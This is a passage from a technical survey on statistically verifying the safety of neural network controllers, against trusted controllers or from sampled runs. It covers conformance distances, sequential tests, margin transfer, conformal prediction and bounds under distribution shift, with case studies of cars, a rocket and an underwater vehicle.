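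Even when applied to the margin, a tolerance of 0.40 would allow a network to leave the lane in almost 40% of runs if the original controller never did. In the invented lane example, the true KS distance is 0.01, so the neural controller conforms at c = 0.02. Showing this with 95% confidence typically takes more than 37,000 runs of each controller, because D must be clearly below 0.02.

Conformance also counts a safer controller as different. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) studies a related setting, in which controllers are designed in a simulator and their expected safety cost must stay below a limit in reality. A one-sided comparison is enough there, because the gap between simulator and reality increases the amount of real data needed only if the real cost is higher than the simulated one. For the margin, the engineer can likewise use the one-sided KS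 distance, which lowers the constant from 1.358 to 1.224 and saves about 19% of the runs.

### Comparing two success rates directly

Recent work in robotics mostly compares a single success rate or average score, rather than success rates across a family of specifications. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) defines a controller's performance gap as the absolute difference between its expected performance in simulation and in reality. If performance is 1 when a run meets the specification and 0 otherwise, a performance gap below c is probabilistic conformance for a single formula.

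The newer tests also handle early stopping correctly. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced STEP, a sequential test of which of two robot controllers succeeds more often. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the idea to any score between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of a task completed. Their test, N-SCORE, starts with a number X = 1 and multiplies it after each pair of runs by

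1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and the old controller, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the test chooses from earlier results. If the new controller is no better on average, this factor has an average of at most 1, and the probability that X ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The engineer can therefore check X after every pair and declare the new controller better as soon as X reaches 20. On data from more than 4,500 runs of real robots and 2,000 simulated runs, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer runs than standard tests with a fixed sample size.

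Graded scores can be misleading for safety, because a controller can have a higher average margin and still fail more often. Suppose one car always stays 0.5 metres inside the lane edge, while another stays 0.7 metres inside in 95% of runs but ends 0.5 metres outside in the other 5%. The second car has the higher average margin, 0.64 metres. When comparing controllers for safety, the engineer should therefore score each run 1 if it met the specification and 0 if it did not.

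N-SCORE tests whether the new controller is better, but a replacement may only need to be nearly as good. With the tolerance c added, the factor becomes 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀ + c), and the test is whether the new controller's success rate is less than c below the old one's. In the lane example, with c = 0.02 and ξ fixed at 0.51, X reaches 20 after about 1,000 pairs of runs on average. The conformance test needs more than 37,000 runs of each controller because it covers every value of r, while the direct test covers only r = 0.

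### Other directions since 2021

Wang and colleagues noted that no common temporal logic could express their definition of conformance in a single formula, because it covers infinitely many specifications. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Ahmadian and Torfah, 2026) proposes a logic with operators for averages and maxima over runs. One of its examples, the worst-case difference between two output probabilities, has the same form as conformance. Ahmadian and Torfah use this example to study how programs leak secrets, and they need extreme value theory to estimate maxima. The KS distance makes that unnecessary for a monotone formula, because one bound covers every threshold.

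Qin and colleagues object that two systems can satisfy a specification equally often while their individual runs differ completely, so they compare runs in pairs instead. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) continuously checks during operation whether a model's dynamics still match the machine's behavior.

Research on networks that imitate model predictive controllers, the application Wang and colleagues chose, has also limited the imitation error. Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, derive such a limit from how fast the network's output can change with its input, and use it to decide how densely the training examples must cover the possible states. If the original controller tolerates command errors up to that limit, its guarantees also hold for the network. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear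 Model Predictive Control* (2026) used 100 random starts to test a network built on this principle. The error stayed within the limit, and no run violated a constraint.

*Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025) uses a statistical version for a power tool whose controller must issue a command every millisecond. A simulated run succeeds only if the error stays below a limit throughout, and the network passes if a lower confidence bound on the share of successful runs exceeds a chosen threshold. A run with a brief, large error therefore fails even if it recovers, whereas the settling-time formula would ignore an error that occurred after the car first came near the centre.

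## Comparing runs pair by pair and carrying a guarantee across

Qin and colleagues compare two systems run by run. They give both the same input, measure the distance between the two trajectories, and look for a bound that this distance rarely exceeds. Subtracting this bound from a safety margin established for the first system gives a safety margin for the second.

### The distance between two runs

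Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the random trajectories of two systems that receive the same input, which can include the starting state, known disturbances and uncertain parameters. Let d(Y₁, Y₂) be a distance between trajectories. The systems are (ε, δ)-conformant if

P(d(Y₁, Y₂) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

For safety margins, the natural choice for d is the largest distance between the two runs at any one moment. Two cars conform with ε = 0.3 metres and δ = 0.05 if, in at least 95% of paired runs, they are never more than 0.3 metres apart at the same moment.

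Qin and colleagues give two examples to show that a divergence between the trajectory distributions is the wrong tool. In one, the first system always outputs 0 and the second always outputs ε. Their runs are never more than ε apart, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite because each system produces only outputs that the other never does. In the other example, both systems draw a number from the same uniform distribution between 0 and a. The divergence is zero, but if the two draws are independent, they lie within ε of each other only with probability

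2ε/a − ε²/a²

which is close to zero when a is large. For a = 1 metre, only about 10% of pairs are within 5 centimetres.

The example is a sound objection to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite there, and to total variation, which is 1. It is not an objection to the Wasserstein distance, which is exactly ε between the two systems, although the paper lists that distance among the unsuitable measures.

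The zero divergence, by contrast, means that the two systems have the same distribution of trajectories. They therefore meet every specification equally often, and neither is safer, even though their paths differ from pair to pair. The two systems could even be the same car on two different days, and under the definition, the car would not conform to itself.

That verdict depends on whether the paired runs share their randomness. For a = 1 metre, 95% of pairs differ by at most 0.78 metres if the runs are independent, but the distance is 0 if one shared input determines both numbers, because the two are then identical. The paper uses both kinds of pairs. Its plotted runs start from the same state, but its theorem for estimating the distance from data assumes independent draws. A reported value of ε is therefore hard to interpret unless the engineer also states what the paired runs had in common.

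Running both controllers under the same conditions can reveal a change that is not visible in the overall distributions. In the earlier example, where the network swaps the trusted controller's daytime and nighttime margins, the engineer can see the difference by pairing daytime runs with daytime runs.

### Carrying a margin across

Suppose the first system has a margin of at least c in a fraction 1 − δ′ of its runs, and the two systems are (ε, δ)-conformant. The transfer theorem states that the second system has a margin of at least c − ε in a fraction 1 − δ − δ′ of its runs. The proof has two steps:

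1. If two runs are never more than ε apart, their margins differ by at most ε. Each basic condition measures a distance to a boundary, which changes by at most ε when the state moves by ε. The rest of the margin consists of minimums, maximums and changes of sign, and these cannot enlarge the difference.
2. The first run has a margin below c with probability at most δ′, and the pair is more than ε apart with probability at most δ. At least one of these happens with probability at most δ + δ′. In all other cases, the second run has a margin of at least c − ε.

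For example, if the first car stays at least 0.5 metres inside the lane edge in 95% of runs, and the two cars stay within 0.3 metres of each other in 95% of pairs, the second car stays at least 0.2 metres inside in at least 90% of runs. The figure falls from 95% to 90% because the 5% of runs where the first car gets too close to the edge may not overlap with the 5% of pairs where the cars are too far apart.

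Neither step restricts how the engineer pairs the runs, and the conclusion concerns only the second system, so it holds for any pairing. The pairing with the smallest distances gives the strongest guarantee. Giving paired runs the same start and disturbances is a good way to keep ε small, but the theorem doesn't require it.

The largest separation between two runs is sensitive to timing. Suppose a car drives from one stop to the next, reaching 15 metres per second, and a second car does the same a tenth of a second later. At full speed they are 1.5 metres apart. Qin and colleagues also use the Skorokhod distance, which shifts the timing of one run to match the other and then takes the larger of the time shift and the remaining separation. For these two cars it is only 0.1. But to carry a margin across, the engineer must multiply this distance by 1 + K, where K is the fastest rate at which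 the position changes. The margin then falls by 16 × 0.1 = 1.6 metres, slightly more than the 1.5 metres it loses with the largest separation.

### The Dubins car

The paper's main example is a Dubins car, a simple model that treats a vehicle as a point moving in a plane. The car turns at a prescribed rate, and its speed is chosen by one of two controllers designed by different methods. Neither controller is a neural network. The specification requires the car to be inside a series of 50 target regions at the right times. Each run starts at a random point in a square with sides of length 1, and small random disturbances act on the car's position.

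Qin and colleagues used conformal prediction on 1,000 pairs of runs to obtain a 95% bound of 0.7163 on the largest separation within a pair. The bound is the 951st smallest of the 1,000 distances. In a test on another 1,000 pairs, 95.6% fell within it. If a margin is guaranteed at 95% for the first controller, that margin minus 0.7163 is guaranteed at 90% for the second.

The first controller's margin at 95% is about 0.30, so the margin carried over is about −0.42. A negative value means only that the theorem cannot show that the second controller succeeds. The second controller does succeed, with a margin of 0.11 at 95% when the paper calculates it directly from that controller's own runs. Accepting more bad pairs helps little. With δ = 0.2, the distance bound is still 0.60, so the margin carried over is −0.30, and the guarantee covers only 75% of runs.

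The direct calculation needs no extra data, because every pair already contains a run of the second system. An engineer who has those runs and cares about one specification is better off computing the runs' margins directly. The transfer theorem is more useful when a supplier reports ε without the runs, when the bound comes from a proof instead of samples, or when the engineer wants one bound to cover many specifications, including ones written later. The margins of those specifications must be measured in the same units as the distance.

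The same paper compares two learned lane-keeping controllers on a left turn in the CARLA simulator. The car must stay within 2.25 metres of the lane centre, and the 95% bound on the separation, from 700 pairs of runs, is 1.88 metres. Starting positions are uniform up to 1 metre on either side of the centre, so 5% of runs start more than 0.95 metres from it. However well the first controller drives, its margin at 95% therefore cannot exceed 1.30 metres. Subtracting the bound on the separation leaves a margin of at most −0.58 metres for the second controller, so the theorem could not have shown that it obeys the rule.

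All these bounds average over starting states. Qin and colleagues also define a stricter form of conformance for inputs an attacker may choose. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance stays below ε for all inputs at once. For the Dubins car, they divided the square of starting positions into 25 cells, simulated 650 runs in each, and added an allowance for starts between the grid points. This gave a bound of 0.8249.

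However, the proof supports the weaker statement that, for each start separately, the distance rarely exceeds the bound. The disturbances that push the distance over the bound can differ from start to start. If each of 20 starts had its own separate 5% of such disturbances, every disturbance would violate the bound for one of the starts. The bound would then hold 95% of the time for each start, but never for all 20 at once. The paper's tests, in which at least 99.96% of runs stayed within the bound, also use one start per run, so they cannot detect this difference. The weaker statement is still useful because it rules out any start from which the two controllers usually end up far apart.

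### The risk verification gap

Cleaveland and colleagues use a similar argument to transfer risk from a simulator to the machine it represents. They treat the negative of the safety margin as a cost and summarise its distribution with a risk measure, a rule that assigns one number to a random cost. Two such measures are common in finance:

- **Value-at-risk** at level β is the smallest number that the cost does not exceed in a fraction β of runs. With the sign reversed, it is the margin that a fraction β of runs reach.
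- **Conditional value-at-risk** is the average cost in the worst 1 − β of runs. With the sign reversed, it is the average margin in those runs.

For the invented lane-keeping controllers, at β = 0.9, the measures give these margins:

| Controller | Margin that 90% of runs reach | Average margin in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
| Neural, leaves the lane in 1% of runs | 0.09 m | −0.01 m |

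The value-at-risk hardly changes because it does not depend on how bad the worst 10% of runs are, but the conditional value-at-risk does, so it reveals the fault.

The risk verification gap is the increase in risk from the nominal system, such as a simulator, to the real one. If paired trajectories are never more than Δ apart in any run, the gap is at most Δ for both measures. If the largest separation Γ varies from run to run, the gap is at most the risk of Γ, provided that the risk measure is subadditive, meaning that the risk of a sum of two costs never exceeds the sum of their risks.

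Conditional value-at-risk is subadditive, but value-at-risk is not. Suppose one cost is 1 in 6% of runs and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 in a different 6% of runs. At the 90% level, both have a value-at-risk of 0. Their sum is 1 in 12% of runs, so its value-at-risk is 1. Qin and colleagues mistakenly list value-at-risk as subadditive. Cleaveland and colleagues note in an appendix that it isn't, but still report gap bounds based on it. Applying the transfer theorem to these bounds combines two statements at 90% into one at 80%, so the engineer would need both at 95% to reach 90% for the real system.

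#### The racing car

Cleaveland and colleagues tested these bounds on six neural networks that steer the small racing car, an F1/10 model, round a right-hand turn in the hallway. Each network receives 21 readings from the laser scanner and was trained with an idealised version of it. The researchers then tested the networks with two less perfect versions of the scanner. In one, five randomly chosen readings drop out for the whole run, as they might if the beams hit reflective surfaces. The other is a generative network trained to imitate recordings from a real scanner.

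The learned scanner was checked by comparing the steering commands it led to on the straight part of the hallway with those from real readings. For all six networks, the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of commands was smaller than with either of the other scanner models. For controller 6, it was 1.3, compared with 7.6 for the idealised scanner. This supports the learned scanner as a sensor model but does not measure how often the car crashes.

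The next table gives the margins that 90% of runs reach, from 50,000 runs for each network and scanner. The last column gives the margin that the gap bound predicts for the learned scanner, based on the runs with dropped readings.

| Controller | Idealised scanner (m) | Dropped readings (m) | Learned scanner (m) | Carried over to the learned scanner (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | −0.111 | −0.122 | −2.02 |
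| 2 | 0.059 | −0.084 | −0.085 | −1.83 |
| 3 | 0.037 | −0.165 | −0.119 | −1.57 |
| 4 | 0.091 | −0.026 | −0.106 | −1.59 |
| 5 | 0.067 | −0.041 | −0.080 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.050 | −0.030 | −0.055 | −0.81 |

All six networks look safe at this level with the idealised scanner, but none does with either of the other two. The values include an allowance for sampling error, and a negative value means that more than 8% of the recorded runs broke the rule. The ranking also changes with the scanner. Controller 1 has the largest margin with the idealised scanner and the smallest with the learned one, while controller 6 ranks fifth with the idealised scanner and first with the learned one.

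The bounds are correct but far too cautious. For controller 6, the margin falls by about 0.025 metres between the two imperfect scanners, but the bound allows for a fall of 0.78 metres. One reason is that the distance between runs counts every difference in position. A car that is a metre behind another in a straight hallway is no closer to the wall, yet the bound subtracts the full metre from its margin.

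Setting Δ to the largest separation among 5,000 pairs gives still weaker bounds, between −2.7 and −3.0 metres. These bounds are also less secure, because future runs could be further apart than any pair in the sample. The paper proves that if one controller leads another by at least 2Δ on the nominal system, it will be at least as good on the real one. Here that would require a lead of more than 5 metres, but the margins with dropped readings differ by at most 0.14 metres.

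The conditional value-at-risk with dropped readings was a better guide to the ranking. It put the six networks in the same order as the learned scanner did, except that controllers 2 and 4 were swapped. Controller 4 had the best margin at the 90% level with dropped readings but did badly in its worst runs, and those runs predicted its performance with the learned scanner. This pattern was observed in six networks, and the theorem does not imply it.

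#### The underwater vehicle

The other case study is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline on the seafloor and scans it with sonar. It may leave the right range of distances from the pipeline, but must return within a set time. Cleaveland and colleagues trained four networks on a simplified model, each with a different permitted range, and then ran them in a detailed physics simulator. They used 5,000 runs of the simplified model and 300 of the detailed one for each network. The margins at the 90% level are again in units of distance:

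| Range used in training | Simplified model | Detailed simulator | Allowance for the difference in path | Carried over to the detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.1 | 7.9 | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| 15 | 1.9 | −5.1 | 30.0 | −28.1 |
| 30 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 15.6 | −7.3 |
| 50 | 10.1 | 8.4 | 15.8 | −5.7 |

Three of the four networks meet the specification at this level in the detailed simulator, but the bound cannot establish this for any of them. The simplified model correctly identifies the worst network. The figures for the detailed simulator are less certain than the paper suggests. With only 300 runs, the paper's sampling-error formula raises the 90% level to 106%, above the maximum possible 100%, so it can't support the stated 95% confidence.

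Qin and colleagues found the carried-over guarantee similarly conservative when they compared two versions of an F-16 control system that prevents collisions with the ground. The average altitude margin in the worst runs was 62.3 for both versions. The corresponding average of the separation between paired runs was 200.3, and subtracting it left a carried-over margin of −138. The separation includes the full difference in altitude even when the aircraft is high above the ground, where that difference does not affect how low it comes.

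Estimating Γ also requires runs of the real system, and Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge that the same runs could be used to estimate its risk directly. They add that the two runs in each pair should share all their random quantities, which is possible with two simulators but perhaps not with a simulator and a real machine, since a gust of wind outdoors can't be replayed. Pairing independent runs would still give a valid bound for conditional value-at-risk, but the separations, and hence the allowance, would usually be larger.

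### Bounds that hold for every allowed input

An engineer can avoid these problems by proving a limit on the separation. If the limit Δ holds for every run, the guarantee carries over with its margin reduced by Δ and its probability unchanged.

The simplest proofs follow the separation from step to step. Suppose that two systems D apart at one step are at most aD + b apart at the next, where a measures how strongly the loop amplifies an existing difference and b is the new difference that each step adds. If both start in the same state, then after k steps they are at most

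b × (aᵏ − 1)/(a − 1)

apart. When a is below 1, this never exceeds b/(1 − a). When a is above 1, it grows exponentially. Cleaveland and colleagues derive a bound of this form, in which a combines the sensitivities of the dynamics, the sensors and the neural network, and b comes from the largest possible differences in disturbance and noise. They also show that the bound need not grow if the closed loop is incrementally input-to-state stable, meaning that the separation between two runs is limited by the difference between their disturbances, however long the runs last. The engineer has to prove this property for the loop in question.

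#### Two networks that land a rocket

Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024), in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, apply the step-by-step argument to a network that engineers retrain after proving the original safe. They want to reuse the old proof. It is not enough to show that both networks give nearly the same command in the same state, because after the first step the two machines are in different states. Habeeb and colleagues therefore call two networks K₁ and K₂ (L, ε)-conformant if, for all states x₁ and x₂ in a chosen region,

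‖K₁(x₁) − K₂(x₂)‖ ≤ L × ‖x₁ − x₂‖ + ε

Here ε bounds the difference between the commands in the same state, and L bounds how much a difference between the states can add to it. For a machine with linear dynamics x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k), the separation follows the formula above with a = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖L and b = ‖B‖ε.

Habeeb and colleagues check the condition by joining the two networks into a larger one that outputs the difference between the two inputs and the difference between the two commands. An existing verification program then computes every combination of outputs that the larger network can produce. When the networks did not conform, the program usually found a violation within seconds. Proving conformance took longer, and the time grew with network size.

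Their case study is a rocket whose network chooses the thrust from its height and speed. The rocket has ‖A‖ = 1.001 and ‖B‖ = 0.1. A second version has artificial damping that shrinks both height and speed by 20% at each step. For L = 1 and ε = 2, the formula gives these limits on the sum of the differences in height and speed:

| Machine | a | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
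| Rocket | 1.101 | 3.20 | about 30,000 |
| Damped version | 0.901 | 1.31 | 2.02 |

Unless it speeds up, a rocket that starts at a height of 60 and a speed of 40 needs at least 1,500 steps to reach the ground, and the limit for the undamped rocket becomes useless long before then. In simulations, the distance between the two rockets always stayed below the limit. Choosing a smaller L makes the limit grow more slowly, but the networks may then conform only for a larger ε. Habeeb and colleagues found that the smallest possible L gave the tightest limit.

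The limit also applies only while both rockets stay in the region where the program checked the networks. That region covers speeds from 0 to 40, but the networks were trained on landings that began at speeds between 40 and 55. A proof for those landings would need a larger region.

#### Staying close to a reference model

The step-by-step bound grows so fast because it uses only the sizes of A, B and L, which leaves out how a controller can push the machine back towards its course. The Keep-Close method, from Zenati and Aouf's *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach* (2026), accounts for this. It compares the machine under the neural network with a linear reference model under a trusted controller. Both start in the same state, and the method analyses the difference between them as a dynamical system.

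The difference between the two commands has two main sources. The network responds to the machine's deviation from the reference, and the derivatives of the network describe how strongly. The network also differs from the trusted controller in the reference state itself, which is its training error. Zenati and Aouf approximate this error by a linear function and treat the remainder as an uncertainty. They describe this and other uncertainties, such as time delays, with integral quadratic constraints, which are inequalities that limit how an uncertain part can respond to its input. Finally, they search for an energy-like function of the difference whose growth the inputs limit. If a computer finds one, it proves two bounds:

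total deviation < γ × S

peak deviation < σ × S

The total deviation is the square root of the squared deviation added up over time. S is the size of the reference model's command signal and state, measured in the same way. Unlike the bound on the total, the peak bound applies at every moment, so the engineer can subtract it from the reference model's safety margin. Suppose the reference car has a margin of 0.4 metres, S is 5 and σ is 0.05. The peak deviation is then at most 0.25 metres, so the car under the neural network has a margin of at least 0.15 metres for every uncertainty the analysis covers. If the command and state stay at a constant size, S doubles when the run becomes four times as long. The guarantee therefore weakens over time, though much more slowly than an exponential bound.

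In one of the paper's examples, a network with 13 hidden neurons moves a single-joint robot arm to a commanded angle. The reported γ is 0.04009, which would keep the total deviation to about 4% of S. The proof requires the difference between the angle θ and sin θ to lie between 0 and 0.364·θ, which is true only up to about 90 degrees from the hanging position. The engineer must therefore show separately that the arm never swings further.

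The published figures for this example also contradict each other. Near the hanging position, gravity pulls the arm back with a strength of 10 per radian, but the trained network pushes it away with 11.2 per radian, according to the derivatives in the paper. With these values, the arm would drift away after the slightest disturbance, so no finite γ could be correct. At least one of the published values must be wrong, so the 4% figure is not reliable evidence about this controller.

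## Bounding failure from sampled trajectories, and what a distribution shift does to the bound

The methods in the last two sections infer a new controller's safety from how close it is to another system. An engineer who can run the new controller many times can bound its failure probability from those runs, without a reference distribution. When the specification is a temporal logic formula, researchers call this statistical model checking.

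### Counting failures

Suppose each run breaks the specification with probability q, independently of the others, and k of n runs fail. The exact upper bound on q at confidence 1 − δ is the value q* that solves

P(at most k failures in n runs, if each fails with probability q*) = δ

If q were larger than q*, a result this good would have a probability below δ. With no failures, the equation becomes (1 − q*)ⁿ = δ. For δ = 0.05 and q* = 0.01, at least 299 runs without a failure are needed to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The neural controller in the lane example, which fails in 1% of runs, would complete 299 runs without a failure only about one time in twenty. The KS test needed about 36,900 runs per controller before its critical value fell to the size of the same fault.

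Each failure raises the number of runs needed:

| Failures observed | Runs needed to show a rate below 1% (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

As with the KS test, the engineer has to choose n in advance. The controller must also be much better than the limit to pass reliably. A controller that fails in 0.5% of runs completes 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time, and one that fails in 0.1% of runs does so 74% of the time.

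*CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing controllers trained by reinforcement learning, uses the exact bound because the normal approximation is unreliable for failure rates near zero. After ten runs without a failure, the approximation gives a confidence interval containing only zero, which would rule out any chance of failure.

Estimating the whole distribution function of the margin to within 0.01 took about 18,400 runs. Estimating a single fraction near one half to within 0.01 still takes about 9,600, so asking about one threshold instead of all of them only halves the number of runs. The rest of the reduction, to 299 runs, comes from the failure rate being close to zero, where random error is small. The larger sample also lets the engineer estimate how often every margin occurs. If a regulator later asks how often the car comes within 20 centimetres of the lane edge, the engineer can answer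 to within 1 percentage point with 18,400 runs, but only to within about 8 with 299.

The count is valid only for a controller that the engineer chose before seeing the runs. If five controllers each fail in 1% of runs, the chance that at least one completes 299 clean runs is about 22%. Dividing the permitted error by five restores the guarantee but raises the requirement to 459 clean runs each. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) divides the state space into cells and applies the same correction to exact binomial intervals for the probability of moving between any two cells under each action. With 1,000 cells and 10 actions there can be 10 million intervals, but the bound depends on δ only through its logarithm, so each interval needs only about five times as many samples as it would alone.

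The failure rates regulators set are still hard to demonstrate through testing. Showing that a rate is below 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour takes about 30 million hours of driving without a fatality, or 34 years of continuous driving by a test fleet of 100 cars.

### Conformal prediction on the safety margin

A failure count shows how often the controller fails but not how comfortably it succeeds. Conformal prediction turns the margins of past runs into a bound that the next run's margin respects with a chosen probability:

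1. Fix the controller and a permitted failure rate δ.
2. Make K calibration runs and record the safety margin of each.
3. Sort the margins from smallest to largest and compute j = ⌊(K + 1)δ⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
4. Take the j-th smallest margin as the bound C.

The guarantee is

P(margin of the next run ≥ C) ≥ 1 − δ

Papers usually state the method for a score that is higher for worse runs, and take the ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest score. If the score is the negative of the margin, the two rules select the same run.

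The proof requires only that the K + 1 runs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent runs from the same distribution are exchangeable, whatever the shape of that distribution. Under exchangeability, the next run's margin is equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1, so the chance that it falls below the j-th smallest calibration margin is at most j/(K + 1), which is at most δ.

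With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, j is 50. For the neural lane-keeping controller, about ten of the margins are negative and the 50th smallest, C, is about 0.04 metres, so the next run keeps at least that distance from the lane edge with probability 95%. If C had been negative, the engineer could not have concluded that 95% of runs are safe. j must also be at least 1, which requires at least 19 runs for δ = 0.05 and 99 for δ = 0.01.

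Each run must be reduced to a single score. *Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (2026) applies the method to a controller that stabilises a power grid's frequency and chooses during operation when to check its predictions. A guarantee for one fixed moment could fail at exactly the moments the controller chooses, so the paper scores each simulated run by the smallest allowance that would have covered every moment, predicted step and machine in it. This also avoids treating overlapping stretches of one run as independent samples.

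### Guarantees on average and for the runs in hand

The probability in the conformal guarantee is taken over both the calibration runs and the next run, so it is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. If an engineer calibrates once before selling the car, and that calibration set happens to contain too few bad runs, the car keeps a bound that later runs violate more often than the guaranteed rate allows.

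For continuous margins, the probability that a new run respects the bound, given the calibration set, varies from set to set according to a Beta distribution with parameters K + 1 − j and j. If C is the smallest of K margins, this gives:

| Calibration runs | Share of new runs at or above C, on average | Share that 95% of calibration sets reach |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99% | 97.0% |
| 299 | 99.67% | 99.0% |
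| 1,000 | 99.90% | 99.70% |

With 99 runs, the average is 99%, but 37% of calibration sets give less than that. The last column is the exact binomial bound again, which shows that the engineer needs 299 runs to guarantee 99% with 95% confidence for the particular calibration set collected.

The difference matters for a certificate in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, by Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025). They trained neural networks to steer a Dubins car past three obstacles into a target region. They simulated 1,000 runs from each of three starting regions, and every run reached the target safely. The same happened when they enlarged one of the regions by 10%, 20% and 30%. They conclude that a future run succeeds with 99.9% confidence, which is the average guarantee for K = 1,000.

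With no failures in 1,000 runs, the exact bound puts the failure rate below 0.3% at 95% confidence. A network that fails in 0.3% of runs would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, and its next run would be three times as likely to fail as the certificate permits. The simulated disturbances were up to three times as large as the set in the problem statement, which made the test more demanding. But they were drawn uniformly at random, so the certificate does not cover disturbances that an adversary chooses.

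### Testing a controller with a backup

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, use conformal prediction twice. Their simulated car must overtake a slower vehicle without leaving the road or hitting that vehicle or an oncoming one. An ordinary controller drives until a neural network predicts danger, and then a learned backup controller takes over. The network estimates how safe the car would remain under the backup, but it can overestimate. They measured the overestimate in 10,000 sampled states, computed a conformal bound on it, and subtracted that bound from each estimate used to decide whether to switch.

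The new switching rule changes which states the car visits, so the final guarantee does not rely on this step. The proposed method is to test the finished combination on N fresh runs and count the failures k. According to the accompanying theorem, the probability of a safe run follows a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. This is wrong if taken literally, because a finished controller's safety probability is a fixed number. But the 5% point of that Beta distribution equals the exact binomial lower bound at 95% confidence, so an engineer can still use it.

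They compared five independently trained networks and an ensemble of all five in 50 runs each, for a permitted error of 6% in the first step:

| Controller | Failures in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary controller alone | 23 |
| With networks 1 to 5 | 4, 11, 1, 2, 3 |
| With the ensemble, choosing the safest network at each step | 2 |

The backup clearly helps, but the exact bound on the failure rate is 12% for the ensemble and 9% for the best single network. The 9% is not corrected for having picked the best of five networks. The ensemble and the best network differ by one failure, and fifty runs are too few to rank them.

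### Sampling the starts and covering every image

A camera image depends on lighting, road texture and other details whose distribution the engineer cannot easily sample. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, therefore treat starting states statistically and images by their worst case. They call this semi-probabilistic verification, and it has four steps:

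1. Train an image generator that turns a state and ten additional numbers into a camera image. The additional numbers stand for variation in the surroundings.
2. Draw N starting states at random.
3. For each start, use a verification program to enclose all states the car could reach within K steps for every permitted value of the ten numbers. Those values may change at every step. The start passes if the whole enclosure is safe.
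4. Convert the fraction v of starts that passed into a bound for all starts.

With confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a random start is safe for K steps is at least

v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))

A start that does not pass may still be safe, because the enclosure can include states the car never reaches.

Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starting states in tests with a taxiing aircraft in a flight simulator, a car in the CARLA simulator and a small racing car in a model city. Their training method, which penalises enclosures that grow quickly and returns to difficult starts more often, gave higher bounds than three existing methods. But at N = 2,000 and 95% confidence, the formula subtracts 3 percentage points from the observed pass rate, so even a controller that passes from every start gets a bound of 97.0%. The exact binomial bound for the same result is 99.85%.

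The guarantee also requires the image generator to be able to match every real image to within a known difference, which the verification must cover. The paper does not report a measured value for this difference. The generator outputs greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels, and Ma and colleagues adapted it to the model city with only 400 photographs. If a reflection or a parked van produces an image unlike any the generator can produce, the guarantee does not cover it, no matter how many starting states passed.

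### Calibration runs from a different distribution

All these bounds assume that future runs follow the same distribution as the test runs. When the test runs come from a simulator, a statistical distance can show how much the guarantee weakens. If the total variation distance between the simulated and the real trajectories is at most ε, the probability of a margin of at least C falls by at most ε:

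P(real margin ≥ C) ≥ 1 − δ − ε

To keep the original guarantee of 1 − δ, the engineer calibrates at the stricter level δ − ε and takes the ⌊(K + 1)(δ − ε)⌋-th smallest margin. For δ = 0.05:

| ε | Which of 1,000 margins gives the bound | Fewest calibration runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50th smallest | 19 |
| 0.02 | 30th smallest | 33 |
| 0.04 | 10th smallest | 99 |
| 0.049 | Smallest | 999 |
| 0.05 or more | None | No number is enough |

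Once ε reaches δ, a shift of the permitted size could make 5% of real runs arbitrarily bad, which is the entire permitted failure rate. More simulation cannot rule this out. A bound based on counting failures must also have ε added to it, so with ε = 0.02, 299 simulated runs without a failure show only that the real failure rate is below 3%.

Zhao and colleagues use a general version for any f-divergence. If a simulated score stays within the bound with probability β, the real score does so with probability at least

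g(β) = smallest z in [0, 1] for which β·f(z/β) + (1 − β)·f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ε

This is the two-outcome inequality from the discussion of distances, with "within the bound" and "outside the bound" as the outcomes. The engineer calibrates at the level β for which g(β) = 1 − δ. For total variation, g(β) = max(β − ε, 0).

The choice of divergence can decide whether any bound exists. With δ = 0.05 and a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01 from the real distribution to the simulated one, converting to total variation with Pinsker's inequality gives ε = 0.071, which leaves no bound. Using the divergence directly gives β = 0.975, so the 25th smallest of 1,000 margins can serve as the bound. Even a divergence of 0.1 leaves a finite bound with about 370 calibration runs. When the divergence in this direction is finite, any failure possible in reality is also possible in simulation, so a large enough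 sample contains it.

### How Zhao and colleagues obtained ε

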